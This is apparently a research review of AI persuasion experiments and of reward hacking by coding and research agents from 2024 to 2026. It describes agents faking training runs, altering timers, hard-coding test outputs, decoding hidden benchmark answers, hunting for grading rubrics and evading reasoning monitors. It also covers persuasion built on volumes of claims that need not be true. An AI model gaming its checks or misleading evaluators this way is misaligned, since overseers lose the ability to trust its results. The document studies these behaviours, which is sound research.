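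The judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so a sincere mistake can persuade as well as the truth. If a judge accepts everything, its accuracy equals the consultant's, so a better consultant makes it more accurate. Assigning the consultant a role hides this benefit. But such a judge catches none of the errors that remain, and if developers used its verdicts as a reward, training would reinforce those errors along with the correct answers. In debates filtered the same way, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

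### What makes models persuasive to people

Most of the judges in these experiments were language models, and the tactics that sway them may not sway people. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' smaller experiment found two weak advocates about equally persuasive, although language-model judges had rated them 139 points apart. Studies of political persuasion have used far more people, but they measure changes of opinion instead of errors on questions with known answers.

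In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Post-training, the further training of an already built model, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing the prompt raised it by as much as 27%. They concluded that these methods were likely to affect how persuasive current and near-future AI is more than using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual.

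The effective methods worked by getting models to find and use information quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that where the methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. Packing a message with factual claims is a simple technique that works on many people, and the claims don't have to be true if readers don't check them.

In the second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could beat the most persuasive people. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top tenth of entrants to a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose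 the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The table gives the average shift toward the persuader's side, compared with an unrelated chat, and how far ahead the unrestricted AI was in the same experiment.

| Persuader | Shift in percentage points | Lead of unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
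| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

The last row is the most informative about technique. Elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues then shortened the AI's replies to about 51 words and slowed them to about 92 seconds each. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

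So the AI's lead over the best people came from writing more and writing faster. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The lead probably didn't come from a rhetorical method that experts lack, since such a method should have given the AI some advantage in short messages too.

The results of coaching fit this explanation, though less clearly. The debaters could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made about 54% more checkable claims, or only 1.6 more per conversation, and their persuasiveness rose by a statistically insignificant 1.0 point. If the AI's advantage had come from a trick that people could copy, rather than from writing 294 words in a second, 43 elite debaters with two four-hour sessions to study it would probably have gained more.

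The quantity of text the AI produced explains its lead over experts much better than it explains its total effect on opinions. Even when limited to short, slow replies, the AI moved opinions about as far as the coached debaters did, and roughly twice as far as online workers had in the first experiment. Choosing the right 51 words takes skill that a weak language model might lack. Neither study shows how much this skill has grown with capability. The 2026 study used several recent models, but measuring growth would require comparing older and newer models under the same limits on length and speed.

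On this evidence, most of the measured gain comes from using more of a simple technique. The technique takes one step and is only loosely tailored to its targets, since the AI was ahead on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues compared. A careful evaluator who checked the claims would catch the false ones, but true claims chosen to favor one side would still get through, as the selective quotations did in consultancy.

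The technique can influence what people do. In a final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The technique may also be harder to defend against than a more complicated deception, because an evaluator with limited time can't check 294 words as fast as a model can write them.

### Persuasion on instruction

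Researchers told nearly all of these models to persuade. The instructions set the goal and often part of the method, such as listing useful quotations or attacking the opponent's case in the second round. The results therefore show what a policy can do when it tries to persuade, but not whether selection would produce the same behavior without such instructions. RLHF did produce it to some extent, by making wrong answers more convincing.

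Experiments that instruct models to defend wrong answers can also underestimate what the models can do. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded, even when the prompt told them not to, and attribute this to training that rewards honesty. A model without that training might have argued the wrong side better, which could have made consultants more misleading and debates less accurate.

Best-of-n adds only a little selection to the instruction, because keeping the best of 16 arguments moves each argument only about 1.8 nats from the prompted model's usual output.

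Arnesen and colleagues came closest to showing which tactics selection favors, because they rewarded the judge's confidence over thousands of pairs of speeches. Their consultant was still assigned a side and had first learned from debate transcripts, but the reward determined which tactics it kept. It became more repetitive, and by the end of training, 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. It also quoted about 70% less than before training, though this drop was barely significant. The debater, trained the same way but with an opponent, nearly doubled the amount it quoted.

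The consultant's tactics were also specific to the judge used in training. Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so consultancy training had found exploits that worked much less reliably on a different judge. The evidence of sophistication is oddly mixed, because the exploits fit their evaluator closely but transferred poorly and relied on a method as simple as repeating oneself.

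This supports the view that selection favors simple tricks, at least for a model with 8 billion parameters. It also shows how much the evaluation setup matters. The debater and the consultant started from the same model and trained against the same judge, but the debater learned to use evidence because it faced an opponent, while the consultant, which had none, came to rely on repetition.

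## Exploits by coding and research agents, 2024 to 2026

A consultant can influence its judge only through what it writes, but a coding agent can also run programs, read files and check whether its attempts worked. It can sometimes access the files that determine its score. Most incidents that people cite as evidence of increasingly sophisticated exploits involve agents like this.

### Faked results in 2024 and 2025

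Many of the early cases come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Nishimura-Gasparian collected them, along with cases from AI developers, in the LessWrong post on increasingly sophisticated and deliberate reward hacking. METR reported one of these cases in November 2024. It had asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script for fine-tuning a language model without changing what the script did. After several failures, o1-preview wrote a version that faked the training.

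METR later tested o3, a newer OpenAI model, on two sets of tasks covering general autonomy and AI research. Between 1% and 2% of o3's attempts contained some reward hacking. On one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It first copied the reference solution's output and labeled this a "cheating route" in a code comment. It later altered the timer so that it could set the recorded speed to any value.

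In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described similar exploits by a reasoning model in training, which was learning to edit programs until their tests passed. In one case, it replaced a software library and 19 other files with dummy versions to pass the tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased tests, meaning it wrote code that handled only the tested inputs. After making a program seven times faster, it made further changes that failed some tests, so it wrote the expected values into the program.

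Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer", an agent that optimizes programs for graphics chips, presented the reference program's answer as its own. Sakana didn't notice the exploit, and independent researchers found it only after the release.

In June 2025, METR reported how often the model hacked under different instructions, in results that Rogero reproduces. The rate was 80% both with the original prompt and when the prompt asked the model not to cheat. It was 70% when the prompt said not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended. Missing instructions therefore explain little of the hacking.

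### Searches for hidden answers in 2026

In several of the 2026 cases, agents looked for answers that the evaluators had tried to keep from them. Rogero describes two involving Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Anthropic reported that when tested on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. In May, METR reported that Opus 4.6 had tried to reward hack in about 80% of its runs on tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. It tried various elaborate ways to obtain the grading rubric.

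METR (2026) found related behavior in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model uncovered a hidden test suite on one task and hidden source code describing the expected answer on another. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days in July. Greenblatt's own summary (2026) adds that the agents spent days trying to get their scorer to accept cheating.

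The table scores these cases on the three marks of sophistication. The scores are judgments based on the published descriptions.

| Reported | Exploit | Dependent steps | Fit to the evaluator | Survival under a more careful evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | o1-preview fakes a training run | One or two | Loose | Low; reading the script exposes it |
| March 2025 | OpenAI model in training replaces files with dummies | One, repeated | Loose; works on many test suites | Low; reading the code exposes it |
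| Early 2025 | Sakana's agent reuses the reference answer | About two | Close | Moderate; its makers missed it |
| Early 2025 | o3 alters a timer | One or two | Close | Low; a separate clock exposes it |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 identifies its benchmark and decodes the answers | At least three | Very close | High if the grader sees only the answer, low if it reads the record |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 seeks MirrorCode's grading rubric | Several | Close | Low; METR detected the attempts |
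| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol uncovers hidden tests | At least two | Close | Low for a reviewer who reads the submissions |
| August 2026 | OpenAI agents coordinate the Hugging Face attack | Many | Close | Low once people investigated |

The later exploits take more dependent steps and are more closely tailored to their evaluators, as the capability hypothesis predicts. In most exploits from 2024 and early 2025, the agent changed something in its own working files, while the 2026 exploits required it to discover something first.

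The list shows no such pattern in survival, but it could hardly reveal one, because it includes only exploits that someone caught. Even the Sakana exploit is on the list only because outsiders examined the code. METR describes Sol's undesirable behavior as fairly overt and is somewhat reassured that OpenAI detected and reported it.

On BrowseComp, two of 18 exploit attempts succeeded (about 11%), which gives a rough idea of how difficult the longer exploits were. If an attempt takes three dependent steps with equal chances of success, each step would succeed about 48% of the time. A model with a 10% chance at each step would succeed once in 1,000 attempts. The estimate rests on only two successes, but it suggests that one of the strongest models of early 2026 could only just carry out this exploit.

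### The case for a trend

Rogero bases his conclusion about capability and sophistication on this history, which he reads as a progression "from straightforward exploits, to deliberate cheating, to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks". Agents also tend to escalate when someone blocks an exploit. For example, when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. This fits the earlier argument that patching an evaluator selects for exploits that are harder to patch, although trying another command is a simple response.

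Nishimura-Gasparian's post gives two explanations for the change. The first is that models have become more capable. Many of the exploits would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024, even one inclined to attempt them, so difficult exploits should become more common once models are capable enough to carry them out. The post leaves open what effect further gains in capability would have.

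The other explanation is that developers now use much more reinforcement learning. It may teach models to persist, to try unlikely solutions when they have nothing better, and to think about how they will be evaluated. If the rewards are also wrong on some tasks, training directly reinforces exploits, and models may carry the habit over to new tasks. Nearly all the cases in the post came from models with extensive reinforcement learning. In one case, Palisade Research told several language models to beat a powerful chess program, and the two that sometimes tampered with the game, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, were both reasoning models.

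These explanations predict different things. If capability is the main cause, a strong model with little reinforcement learning should still find elaborate exploits when it tries, but it might rarely look for them if reinforcement learning is the main cause. Nishimura-Gasparian proposes comparing reasoning models with the models they were trained from, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. That would hold the starting model fixed, though the extra training would also improve its problem-solving ability. Comparing models released over the period can't separate the two causes, because developers increased both capability and reinforcement learning during that time.

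The capability of the later models is also hard to measure. METR normally uses a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. If sophisticated exploits inflate a capability score, sophistication will appear related to capability even if it isn't.

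METR also considered benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol's software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond the state of the art. Yet Sol had the highest detected cheating rate, so something other than capability probably contributed.

### Striking cases and ordinary ones

Both accounts include only incidents that somebody noticed and thought worth publishing. The most elaborate published exploits can become more elaborate over time just because people examine more exploits, even if the typical exploit never changes. Suppose that one exploit in 10,000 takes five dependent steps, every year and for every model. If people examine 1,000 exploits in the first year, they have about a 10% chance of finding such a case. If they examine 100,000 in a later year, they should find about ten.

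Exploits look much more ordinary in samples that nobody picked for being striking. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents worked on machine-learning research tasks, and a judge identified 36 exploits by six models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 produced 24 of these, 22 of which involved writing training data from test items. Two GPT models produced four. In three of those, the agent reran the same method with different random seeds and kept the best score.

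Both tricks predate AI agents and work on almost any benchmark that an agent can run repeatedly. Whether agents hacked at all depended largely on the task. An automated check flagged most runs on one task, while no agent used an exploit in any run on a set of mathematics problems. The models differed mainly in which kind of exploit they used.

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a panel rated 505 exploits by recent models. The exploits mostly used known methods and averaged 6.6 out of 10 for craft but 4.2 for novelty.

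Rogero's own chronology includes a very capable model using a very simple exploit. In June 2026, the software company Cursor had an auditor model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known solution. Opus 4.8 is a later model than the one that decoded BrowseComp's answers, but it usually copied a solution when one was available. The most common exploits can therefore stay simple even as the most elaborate ones become more elaborate.

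MirrorCode is the best reply to this objection, because about 80% of attempts is too many to dismiss as a few rare events. But the figure counts attempts whether or not they succeeded, doesn't separate elaborate methods from simple ones, and comes from a few tasks on which the model was unusually likely to cheat. METR's 2025 test of different prompts found the same 80% rate with the original prompt, when o3's rate across two whole suites was 1–2%. The choice of task can evidently change the rate by a factor of 40 or more, so these percentages don't form a trend over time.

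Exploits can become more sophisticated without becoming more frequent. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that reward hacking had fallen over time among Anthropic's reasoning models.

### More tools and longer tasks

Later agents also had more opportunities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology pointed out in late 2025 that running code and searching the internet give agents many new, unintended ways to solve a task. Some of these take very little skill. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models looking up the answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. On another benchmark, agents found information about future fixes in the history of the code they were working on.

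A model without a browser can't look up an answer, however capable it is, so the absence of such exploits before 2024 may partly reflect what developers allowed models to do. The BrowseComp exploit depended on internet access, but sixteen of the eighteen attempts failed even with it.

Longer and harder tasks add to the problem. Nishimura-Gasparian observed that many exploits came after the model had tried and failed to do the task normally, as o1-preview did before it faked the training. Similarly, in *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) began to cheat during training when their true reward stopped rising or started to fall. If models are more likely to cheat when honest effort stalls, giving the same model harder work will produce more exploits.

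The Sol evaluation fits this explanation. METR had no data left for several long tasks after it discarded the cheating attempts, so every attempt on those tasks involved cheating. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't reward hack on standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions. An old model that spends ten minutes on an easy task has fewer reasons to cheat and less time to work out an elaborate exploit.

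Task length may affect even a series that counts only steps. An agent with hours to spend can try many approaches and build on partial successes, so its exploits can take more steps than those of an agent with a few minutes. But developers give agents long tasks because the agents have become capable enough to attempt them. Task length is partly an effect of capability, so correcting for it completely would remove some of the effect that the capability hypothesis describes.

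### Closer scrutiny

Evaluators have also become better at finding exploits. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating. Cursor's audit also used a model to examine hundreds of runs. Reviewers who check only final answers would miss many of these exploits, especially the subtle ones.

Written reasoning affects how deliberate an exploit appears. Rogero cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. A model that writes no reasoning leaves no such evidence, whatever it computes before answering. In the earlier sorting example, the same exploit appeared once with a mistaken rationale and once with an accurate one, so the behavior alone reveals little about whether an exploit is deliberate. Part of the apparent shift from accidental to deliberate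 exploits may therefore come from developers making models reason in readable text.

Better detection also makes later improvements hard to interpret. In its report on Sol, METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, illustrates the difficulty. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those involving work by agents. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognizing evaluations, and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

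Similar scores could mean that the newer model behaved about the same, or that it behaved worse in ways the evaluations missed. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that behavior has worsened. The improvement in evading monitors is some evidence about survival, the mark that the incident list can't assess. But it shows only what the model could do in tests, not that its ordinary exploits now escape notice.

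Cheating rates from late 2026 vary too widely between models to suggest a common trend. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in tests by the security company Gray Swan. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok on another benchmark.

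### Trained habits and reasoning in the moment

The simplicity hypothesis is about what training reinforces, but many of these exploits happened in evaluations. When o3 altered the timer and Opus 4.6 decoded the BrowseComp answers, training was not reinforcing those actions. The models either had a habit from earlier training or worked out the exploit during the task. By contrast, the dummy files appeared in an OpenAI training run, where a successful exploit earned reward and could become more frequent.

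Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet supports the explanation that simple exploits are habits learned in training. The company attributed the model's special-casing of tests to reward hacking during training. Hard-coding expected answers works on many tasks, so training can reinforce it often, and a released model can repeat it with little analysis of the new task.

The most plausible explanation for the BrowseComp exploit combines habit and capability. Training may reinforce a general tendency to look for an easier source of the answer, and a capable model can then use its ordinary research and programming skills to act on it over many steps. Habit alone can't explain the details, because even a model that had been rewarded for finding leaked answers would still have had to identify the benchmark, locate the answers and decode them.

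Under this explanation, an elaborate exploit can appear even if training never rewarded it, as long as training rewarded enough simple ones. The earlier calculation of how long blind selection takes to find five dependent steps then matters less, because the agent can check each step as it goes. An agent trying to persuade a reader usually can't do this, which may be one reason most published cases involve programming. Nishimura-Gasparian suggests another reason, that developers probably give reasoning models more reinforcement learning in programming than in nearly any other field.

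### What an older model could have done

Exploits that special-case tests or fake a result needed little capability. *Countdown-Code* shows that models with a few billion parameters can learn to cheat on programming tasks. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models, including a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, learned about a test system's weaknesses either from the prompt or from training on synthetic documents. Reinforcement learning then led all four to exploit those weaknesses, and prompts that prohibited reward hacking only delayed and reduced it.

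These models were released after 2023 but are much weaker than those in the 2026 incidents. Their results suggest that some older models used few exploits of this kind because they lacked information about them or weren't rewarded for using them. Public accounts of earlier exploits in the training data may also have given later models ideas that their predecessors had to discover.

Altering a timer is a borderline case. The edit is simple and the scoring function was visible to o3, so an older model could probably have made it with a hint. An older model would have been much less likely to do what o3 did, which was to correct a bug in another exploit and then find the timer edit unprompted. The Sakana exploit is harder to judge. Reusing an existing answer takes little code, but doing so there required either some understanding of how the grader ran the two programs or a great many tries.

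A model from before 2024 almost certainly couldn't have carried out the BrowseComp exploit, even with the same tools, because the exploit took several dependent steps that Opus 4.6 itself rarely completed. A model trained before the benchmark was published also couldn't have remembered it, though that is a lack of knowledge more than of ability. The other 2026 exploits in the table also seem too difficult for a pre-2024 model, because they required an agent to investigate an unfamiliar system and act on what it found over a long period. Nishimura-Gasparian's claim about a capability threshold is therefore convincing for these exploits, but much less so for most of those from 2024 and 2025.

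Controlled experiments support the view that difficult exploits require more than an inclination to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, every model hacked less on a set of harder programming problems than on an easier one. The researchers interpret this as a sign that exploits were harder to carry out on the harder set. The falling hack rates in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also support this view. Researchers could use that experiment's design to test the historical claim directly by giving models from 2023 and 2026 the same tools, time and hint that a hidden answer exists.

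## Whether stronger models exploit graders more often, and what else differs between them

Published incidents are mostly exploits that somebody found striking. Benchmarks give many models the same tasks and count every run, so they are a better guide to ordinary behavior. Six benchmarks allow comparisons between stronger and weaker models, but their results conflict.

### Six benchmarks that disagree

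*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures exploitation using programming tasks that can't be passed honestly. It takes existing tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in large software projects, and changes their tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version of each task, a single test expects a wrong value, such as 3 instead of 2. In the other, two tests require different results for the same input. The prompt tells agents to stop and explain if they find a flawed test, so any pass counts as an exploit.

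Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally exploit tests more. GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models on the original tasks, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one wrong value. Claude models were an exception to the trend, since Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 exploited tests less than the older, weaker Sonnet 3.7.

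*SpecBench* found the opposite trend. Its agents built 30 systems from scratch, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined features that the specification already required. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Cursor also measured how far models depend on finding published answers. According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Cursor ran the same bug-fixing tasks in an ordinary environment and in a sealed one with no project history and almost no internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, sealing lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 1 point and that of the newer Opus 4.8 by 14.1 points. The drops for GPT models were generally smaller and did not grow in newer models. Cursor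 sells a coding tool, and the audit helps its case for its private benchmark, but the audit also reports that Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

The other three benchmarks found no clear overall trend. *EvilGenie* gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. Exploitation showed no significant trend over time across all models, though it fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, analyzing logs and speeding up programs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* compared 12 models on text games with planted exploits.

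Thaman and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* each tested so few models that one or two can substantially change the correlation between capability and exploitation. The success and exploit rates Thaman lists for each model have a correlation of about 0.26. Without the two Claude 4.5 models, which never exploited a standard task, it rises to about 0.61. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the correlation between hacking and winning without hacking is about 0.33, but it falls to about 0.08 without Gemma 4, the weakest player.

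| Benchmark | What counts as an exploit | Models | Measure of capability | Result for stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | Eight, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba | Score on the original tasks | More exploits, except among Claude models |
| *SpecBench* | Gap between visible and hidden tests | GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several others | MMLU score | Smaller gap |
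| Jain | Drop in score in a sealed environment | Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Composer 2.5 | Mainly how new the model is | Larger drop, except among GPT models |
| *EvilGenie* | Hard-coded answers or altered tests | Ten, from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek | Problems solved | Fewer exploits among Anthropic's reasoning models |
| Thaman | A logged shortcut, even if the answer is right | 13, from four developers | Task success | No clear trend |
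| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | Use of a planted exploit | 12, from seven developers | Wins without hacking | No clear trend |

### How the definitions produce the disagreement

These results estimate different quantities, so their numbers should not be compared directly. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise avoid numerical comparisons between papers when differences in method change what the numbers estimate.

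In *SpecBench*, every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores is roughly 100% minus the hidden score. If one model passes 98% of the visible tests and 50% of the hidden ones, and a stronger model passes 98% and 80%, the gap shrinks from 48 points to 18 because the stronger model builds better software. Both models could still have used the same number of deliberate exploits.

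The programs the researchers inspected support this explanation. On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for selecting, joining and grouping records. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. The researchers don't consider this deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare.

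The most blatant deliberate exploit came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program controlling the run selected the table over this compiler because it ranked candidates only by their visible scores. The exploit is fairly simple despite its length, since it takes about two steps and any new test exposes it.

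The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have the opposite bias. No honest solution can pass the tests, so an agent can only exploit them, fail or stop. Extra skill makes exploits easier to carry out. It can lower the exploit rate only if it also makes the agent more likely to notice and report the conflict between the specification and the tests.

Whether partial solutions count as reward hacking can also change a comparison between models. In *EvilGenie*, some programs solved small inputs properly but returned a fixed guess for large ones. *EvilGenie* calls these heuristic solutions undesirable but doesn't count them as reward hacking. On 145 problems with clear specifications, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, hard-coded answers in 2.1% of cases and wrote heuristic solutions in 20.7%. Codex, running GPT-5, did each in 0.7%. Claude Code's rate is three times Codex's if only hard-coded answers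 count, and about 16 times if heuristic solutions count too.

Jain measured lost points, which can greatly understate the number of exploits. Opus 4.8 originally scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro, and Cursor's auditor model traced 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, to retrieved fixes. But sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14.1 points, so the model could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fixes. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

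### Models of equal ability

Thaman's tests suggest that capability doesn't largely determine how often models exploit graders. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed similar shares of tasks, 87.9% and 88.5%, but the exploit rate was 11.8% for o3 and zero for Opus 4.5.

Cursor's sealed scores allow a similar comparison because they measure bug-fixing with the main shortcuts blocked. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which Cursor also ran in both environments, these four had similar sealed scores:

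| Model and effort setting | Sealed score | Drop from the ordinary score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium | 75.7% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 74.4% | 5.2 |

The drops vary widely, although the sealed scores differ by less than 2 points. The audit gives no margins of error, so a difference of about a point could be noise. On SWE-bench Pro, the weaker model apparently relied more on leaked answers. Composer 2.5's score fell 20.7 points to a sealed score of 54.0%, while Opus 4.8 had a sealed score of 73.0%.

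The effort setting, which controls how much work a model puts into a task, also matters. Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower settings, and 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. The model was the same at all five settings, so training and size can't explain the difference. More effort probably gives the model more chances to look for a published fix. Jain adds that models attempted more hacks when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Someone who compares the newest model at maximum effort with an older one at an ordinary setting could mistake extra effort for extra capability.

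### Training style

Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more reinforcement learning. The best attempt to separate the two effects compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data). DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, and trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Thaman found exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 (95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 2.6%) and 13.9% for R1-Zero (from 10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks.

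R1-Zero also completed slightly more tasks, 81.2% compared with 77.8%. This small gain is unlikely to explain a 23-fold rise in exploits, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 82.0% with an exploit rate of 0.6%. Something in the later training probably caused most of the rise.

Reinforcement learning alone may not explain the difference between R1-Zero and V3. Thaman points out that the two models differ in all their post-training. R1-Zero received reinforcement learning but not the training on example answers that V3 received. It may have learned to take shortcuts from its rewards, or it may have lacked examples that discourage them.

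OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, had an exploit rate of 0.9%, while the reasoning models o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 had rates between 6.8% and 11.8%. But reasoning models also tend to be more capable. Thaman could directly check the weights and training documents only for the DeepSeek pair, so the comparisons within other companies are weaker evidence about training.

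Results from Anthropic's models suggest that later training can also reduce exploitation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an exploit rate of 3.9%, while the newer and stronger Opus 4.5 had none. *EvilGenie* and *ImpossibleBench* also found that newer Claude models exploited graders less than 3.7 Sonnet did. Anthropic had already reported that 3.7 Sonnet special-cased tests, so it may have trained later models not to. If so, the decline is weak evidence of how capability affects exploitation, and the training could even have hidden an increase that greater capability would otherwise have caused.

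Models also differ in how they respond when allowed to stop. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this option lowered GPT-5's exploit rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which started at about 50%. The option took GPT-5 from exploiting slightly more often than Opus 4.1 to clearly less often.

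Prompt wording can matter even more. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench puzzles, the loosest prompt asked agents to implement the specification and pass all the tests, while the strictest told them to stop if the tests were flawed. GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under the strictest, a larger gap than any difference between models attributed to capability on these benchmarks.

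### Task difficulty

A stronger model can also have a lower exploit rate only because it can solve more of the tasks honestly. Suppose every model exploits 2% of the tasks it can solve honestly and 20% of those it can't. A model that can solve half the tasks has an exploit rate of 11%, while one that can solve 90% has a rate of 3.8%. If researchers gave the stronger model harder tasks, so that it could solve only half of them, its rate would rise to 11%.

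*EvilGenie* gives every model the same problems, so it can't rule out that exploitation has moved to harder tasks instead of declining. Its agents did exploit the tests much more often on nine problems where the tests rejected some valid answers. On these, Codex hard-coded answers four times and Claude Code three times.

Thaman varied difficulty more systematically. The hard versions of the tasks had more data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, but offered the same opportunities to exploit the grader. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones.

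| Model | Exploit rate on standard tasks | Exploit rate on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, though the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models were too small to be statistically significant individually. An exploit rate of zero on standard tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model would never exploit its grader.

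Exploit rates also rose when Thaman linked tasks into longer chains, with a sharp increase at five steps. The fifth step was the first that the agent couldn't check, because the grader used hidden data. So the sharp increase may come from the agent's inability to verify honest work as well as from the chain's length.

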